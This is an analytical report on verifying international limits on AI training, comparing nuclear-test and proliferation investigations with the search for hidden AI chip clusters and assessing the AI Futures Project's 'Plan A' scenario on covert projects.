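A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the difference mattered. Suppose 100 tremors a year are ambiguous, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always reveals the tremor's cause.

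| | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a single secret test | 3% | 7% |
| Chance of catching at least one of ten | 27% | 53% |

Seven inspections are much better than three against a long series of tests, but neither number would worry a government that needed only one test. If better seismology had cut the ambiguous tremors from 100 to 43, three inspections would have been as likely to catch a single test as seven were with 100 tremors.

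Monitoring for nuclear tests later improved by combining several kinds of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes how the organisation preparing for the comprehensive test-ban treaty now uses seismic readings together with low-frequency sound, underwater sound and radioactive particles or gases. The radioactive traces are especially useful because earthquakes do not produce fresh fission products. However, a well-sealed underground test may release very little, so the absence of these traces is weaker evidence than their presence.

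### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley applies the 1963 problem to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Its purpose would be to warn each side about what the other was doing, and it would not limit anyone's AI.

To check the declarations, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how the machines were used. The same data could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. If the host restricts the data for that reason, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand still more access. Daley's central claim is that these problems reinforce one another, so improving one part of verification can make another worse.

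A list of totals from a data centre may look harmless, but a rival could compare it with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and deliveries to work out a laboratory's schedule. The rival could also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A state deciding what to disclose therefore has to consider what other evidence its rival may hold, now and in the future.

The claim seems right for data from inside a facility, though it rests on history and theory, and nobody has tested it on an AI agreement. It applies less to improvements that need no access. A better seismograph outside the Soviet Union would have reduced the need for inspections without exposing any Soviet laboratory. Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only whether a run complies and lets the host check what the monitor has collected and kept. Daley concedes that whether this can work against a determined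 state is still conjecture.

### What carries over to AI

The order of the Syrian investigation would suit a search for a hidden data centre. Contacts between specialists suggested a project, later reports narrowed the region, satellites found the building and photographs from inside identified it. A large AI site might be easier to spot in one respect, because 10,000 H100-equivalents normally need visible cooling, whereas Al Kibar's cooling water ran through pipes to and from the river.

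The Iraqi case is probably the closer match for most AI evidence, because AI chips, like the tubes, have lawful uses that are far more common than the forbidden one. In both cases, investigators should find out what the buyer's declared use would require before asking whether the goods could serve the forbidden one. An order of 10,000 chips could almost certainly be used to train a secret model, just as every American agency agreed that the tubes could be made into centrifuges.

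### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear work leaves behind substances that hardly anything else produces. IAEA inspectors visited Al Kibar in June 2008, after Syria had demolished and buried the reactor, and still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli bombs, which the agency thought unlikely. A chip that has trained a forbidden model carries no such residue. According to Help Net Security, a finished model's weights and code also give no outward sign of what it will do, although the computing that produced it leaves a measurable footprint.

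Identifying the building also settled much more in Syria than it would in an AI case, because an undeclared plutonium reactor has few innocent explanations. If the interior photographs had shown racks of AI chips instead, officials could have been just as certain about what they were looking at, but they still would not have known what the chips were used for or whether Syria had breached an agreement.

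Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium because it needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory. Proposals to track AI chips follow the same logic. But the computing needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling, while the plutonium needed for a given bomb design stays the same. A training run could therefore stay under an agreed limit and still produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

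Software can also be copied without changing the original. Inspectors can discover that plutonium has been removed from a store by weighing what remains, but copying a model leaves no such shortfall. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Bombing Al Kibar destroyed the reactor, but closing a data centre would not remove a model already copied elsewhere. The copy would still need chips to run on, so counting chips would remain somewhat useful.

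AI projects may also move too quickly for this kind of investigation. In the Syrian case, American intelligence had its first firm reports in 2001 and proof in 2007, before the reactor had started. Huawei's Horinger site went from cleared land to an open building in about 20 months, and 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 operations in another month. An investigation that began when the land was cleared and took as long as the Syrian one would identify such a site about four years after its first large model was finished.

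## Hidden projects that leave little evidence

American intelligence took about six years to identify the reactor at Al Kibar, even though it was a single building with one purpose. Four kinds of AI project could be even harder to find: a small cluster, several small clusters that train one model together, undeclared work inside a declared data centre, and research that needs few chips. The table gives a judgement of how useful each family of evidence would be.

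| Project | Facility | Resource-flow | Organisational | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cluster | Almost none | Moderate, if sales records cover the chips | Weak: few staff | Weak without an address |
| Linked small clusters | Weak: each site looks ordinary | Strong if somebody can count the chips | Moderate: more sites, staff and contracts | Moderate: regular traffic between sites |
| Undeclared work at a declared site | None: the building has an accepted explanation | Weak | Moderate: a team whose work nobody can account for | Strong with access, weak from outside |
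| Research with few chips | None | Almost none | Moderate, and often the only evidence | Weak until somebody applies the results at scale |

### A small cluster

The importance of a small cluster depends on the rule it might break. Of four proposed agreements whose limits Koopmanschap and Barten list, one would forbid single training runs above 10^24 operations, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. At the speed assumed in the 29-day example, 1,000 H100s would reach the strictest limit in 29 days and the loosest in 79 years.

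Such a cluster draws about 1 MW and has no distinctive cooling equipment. Nobody knows how many data centres are at least that large. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number between about 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide, and many other buildings use as much power. At the mid-2025 price, the chips would cost around $31 million, which many companies and some universities could afford. A dozen people might be enough to run them, so there would be few potential whistleblowers.

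Records of chip sales are probably the best remaining lead, because they may include a delivery address. They are much less useful for chips that were sold before anyone began tracking them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see the search for hidden clusters mainly as a problem for the start of an agreement. If every chip made after that went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to find only the chips that already existed.

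### Why the same ability needs fewer chips each year

Training takes fewer operations when researchers find better ways to arrange a model's calculations, select its data or adjust its weights. Scher and Thiergart's estimate is that the computing needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year. New chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Suppose that training a model with a particular ability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, at one kilowatt each:

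| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power with today's chips | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 33 MW | 21 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 11 MW | 4 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 3.7 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | 0.2 MW |

With today's chips, the site drops below 10 MW, where satellite searches become unreliable, after a little over two years. This would take 3.3 years if better algorithms only halved the requirement each year, and 1.4 years if they cut it to a fifth each year.

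A small hidden project may benefit less than these averages suggest. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important algorithmic improvements depends on the scale of training. An improvement that greatly reduces the compute needed for a giant run may do little for a small one.

The table also holds the ability fixed. Leading developers keep using more chips as well as better algorithms, so a project trying to match them might need more chips next year than this year. Falling requirements mainly help a project aiming for an ability other developers already have.

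### Many small clusters training one model

With low-bandwidth methods, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others, instead of exchanging results at every step. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 398*, describes one such method, Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo. In tests on models with 35 million to 4 billion weights, its results were roughly as good as those of conventional training, and it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

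Clark notes that the company Prime Intellect used an earlier method of the same kind to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text. If INTELLECT-1 processed about a trillion fragments, its training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 per cent of a 10^25 run. INTELLECT-1 was trained before February 2025, and public runs have probably grown since.

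The small tests suggest little loss of quality, but they are a poor guide to how much time a much larger run would lose, because slow connections and broken machines could delay it more. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily accept a 30 per cent penalty. This would lengthen a 29-day run to about 38 days, which would hardly deter a government.

Low-bandwidth training also weakens the evidence from data traffic. In the earlier example of two sites training a model with a trillion weights, the link between them carried about 800 times as much data as serving users would. If the sites needed only a hundredth of the bandwidth, the link would carry about eight times as much data as serving users would. A network company could still notice regular exchanges in both directions, but the volume alone would no longer stand out.

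Spreading chips across many sites doesn't reduce their total number, however, so chip accounting becomes relatively more useful. Every extra site also needs a building, a power contract and people. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that somebody would find at least one would be 64 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because one careful organisation would run all 20 sites, so their chances of discovery wouldn't be independent. Investigators who found a site with 500 chips might also treat it as a minor violation unless they could connect it with the others.

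Clusters of gaming cards would be harder to count. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that communication delays and limited memory make small chips far less useful than their raw speed suggests. That seems right for now, but low-bandwidth training makes communication delays less of a handicap, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to make consumer hardware more usable. Scher suggests that an agreement might prohibit research on decentralised training because it endangers verification.

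### Undeclared work in a declared data centre

If a declared site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, 5 per cent of them could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about two months. The building, invoices and monthly electricity bills might look normal, because even sites without hidden projects use only 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average. Outside investigators would depend mostly on insiders and on organisational evidence, such as a group of specialists who don't seem to work on any of the company's products.

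Inspectors with access could learn much more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, security features in the chips, and reruns of declared work to be technically sufficient. The operator keeps a record of each task, and an inspector reruns a random sample to see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the records were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, 60 random checks would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If only 0.5 per cent were false, inspectors would need about 600 checks for the same chance.

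Reruns test only the work that the operator reported. To check that chips listed as idle were idle, inspectors would need power or network measurements. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, as a last resort, inspectors could cut power to the whole facility, which would certainly stop undeclared training there but also everything else.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring known sites will remain feasible for longer than finding unknown ones, because inspectors at a known site can monitor every chip, however few a violation requires. The costs would still rise as more companies became able to commit a violation. Nobody yet knows whether outside instruments could verify all the older chips that lack built-in security. The analysis sets aside legal and commercial obstacles, which may matter more at first. No agreement currently gives a rival government's inspectors this kind of access.

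### Research that needs few chips

Some valuable AI research needs little equipment. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or around 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s would take about four days to perform that many operations. They would cost about $250,000 and draw roughly 10 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

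Facility and resource-flow evidence is therefore almost useless for detecting this research. The organisational methods described earlier, such as interviews and searches for notes, still apply, but investigators need to know whom to ask and where to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

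The other half of the innovations needed more computing. A researcher who tests an idea on thousands of chips becomes easier to detect, even if developing the idea took little computing. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips slows frontier research, so it is hard to say how long a project could continue without running tests that large.

Finished models might also provide evidence. Scher proposes testing models for unexplained gains in ability. If a company's new model performed much better than expected from its declared training, the cause could be unreported research, but it could also be better data or a poor prediction. The method doesn't work if the project never lets outsiders use its models.

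Scher expects that a few people might openly break a research ban and publish their results for ideological reasons, and inspectors could find them through their publications. Reading the literature would reveal very little about a government project, because its researchers would be under orders to keep their work secret.

### The covert project in *Plan A*

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is more optimistic about detecting large hidden projects. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to move their AI chips to data centres that both can inspect. They delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the group expects the two governments to trace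 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China runs the project competently and starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that the United States enforces its own policies competently. A reader who quotes this passage in the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* suggestions for further work gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not yet allow for the chance that the project is discovered later.

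In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The range therefore runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, and Alexander's remaining 1.5 per cent is near the top. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

Past smuggling suggests that the range could be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up about 3 per cent of the world's capacity at the time, more than twice the top of the range. The comparison is imperfect because the smugglers had more than a year and left public evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The scenario also assumes stricter enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

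The AI Futures Project's confidence in detection depends partly on future technology. In the scenario, the supplement's methods, which include lie detectors and AI auditing that protects secrets, have made it possible by 2040 to be very confident that no covert project exists. Existing polygraphs could not justify such confidence. The group thinks somebody would very likely discover a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without the new technology, but it is less sure of that.

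The group also expects a covert project to progress slowly, because it would have far fewer chips than everybody else. The scenario's authors worry about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes extremely fast. Their best guess is that with a tenth of the computing capacity, an intelligence explosion would go six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger differences, the slowdown is:

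slowdown = (others' computing capacity ÷ the project's) ^ 0.78

The exponent is 0.78 because 10^0.78 is about 6. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which gives these results:

| Covert project, H100-equivalents | Others have | Slowdown | Using 3.5 to 8 per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 67 times as much | 26-fold | 10- to 44-fold |
| 500,000 | 200 times as much | 62-fold | 18- to 120-fold |
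| 100,000 | 1,000 times as much | 216-fold | 43- to 512-fold |

So an explosion that took everybody else one year would take the largest of these projects at least ten. The table extrapolates from an estimate for a tenfold difference, and the true relationship might be quite different at a thousandfold. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project's own result was more than a decade for a project that has hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's chips.

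The group says that most of its uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. It also wants more research on two shortcuts that could make a shortage of chips matter less. A covert project might steal a finished model's weights or use distillation to learn from the model's answers.

### What divides the two views

On detection alone, the two views are compatible. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, whereas the AI Futures Project expects a project at least five times larger to be discovered. Koopmanschap and Barten also agree that a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They are more pessimistic because they ask whether inspectors can find every project large enough to break the rules. If inspectors can't, an agreement covers only the chips that its parties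 choose to show.

How large a hidden project must be to matter depends on the agreement's purpose. *Plan A* lets the number of monitored chips grow so much that 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be just 0.05 per cent of the total, and a project using them would probably fall far behind. Under an agreement that switched off most AI chips, the same cluster could be one of the largest in operation. It could also matter under an agreement that bans a particular AI capability, even if others have far more chips.

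The second disagreement is about how much a hidden project would gain from other people's research. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to be public, so that companies can't conceal a dangerous breakthrough and have less reason to race for one. Public research would also help covert projects. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode from the scenario in which a company sees a way to build models that keep learning from small amounts of data. The scenario calls this "a huge gift" to any covert project. Its solution is to restrict algorithmic progress and get most improvement from adding chips, since a covert project can copy a published method but not a data centre.

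Several readers doubt that this would be enough. One objects that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another points out that, if a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million brain-like systems, provided somebody knew how to build them. A third replies to the first that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find such an algorithm. That figure supports the AI Futures Project's view, but the reader gives no source for it.

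Keeping research secret would also be only a partial solution, because it would mostly help against companies and individuals. If American and Chinese inspectors sat in each other's laboratories, as one reader proposes, both governments would learn of any breakthrough. Each could then use it in a hidden project with more chips and expertise than any private group has.

Alexander accepts much of Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about falling requirements. Once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, he writes, agreements that don't depend on trust become impossible. He expects governments to have a few decades at most before this problem becomes pressing. Suppose a dangerous model needs a million H100-equivalents today. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it will reach 100 in just over eight years. If an agreement slowed this to a factor of 1.3 a year, it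 would take 35 years. The AI Futures Project's case therefore depends heavily on restricting algorithmic research, the activity that leaves the least evidence.

The two sides also have little public evidence about what intelligence services can find covertly. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without another state's cooperation. This suggests that their current methods have gaps, though an agency with a good method would probably keep it secret. Arms-control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 forbade each party to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, as Scher notes, but a project hidden from everyone might ignore such a rule.

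A government that can find small clusters may have to keep its methods secret, so its public assurances would be hard to check. That secrecy also makes a covert project riskier to start, because its planners can't be sure which traces a rival can see.
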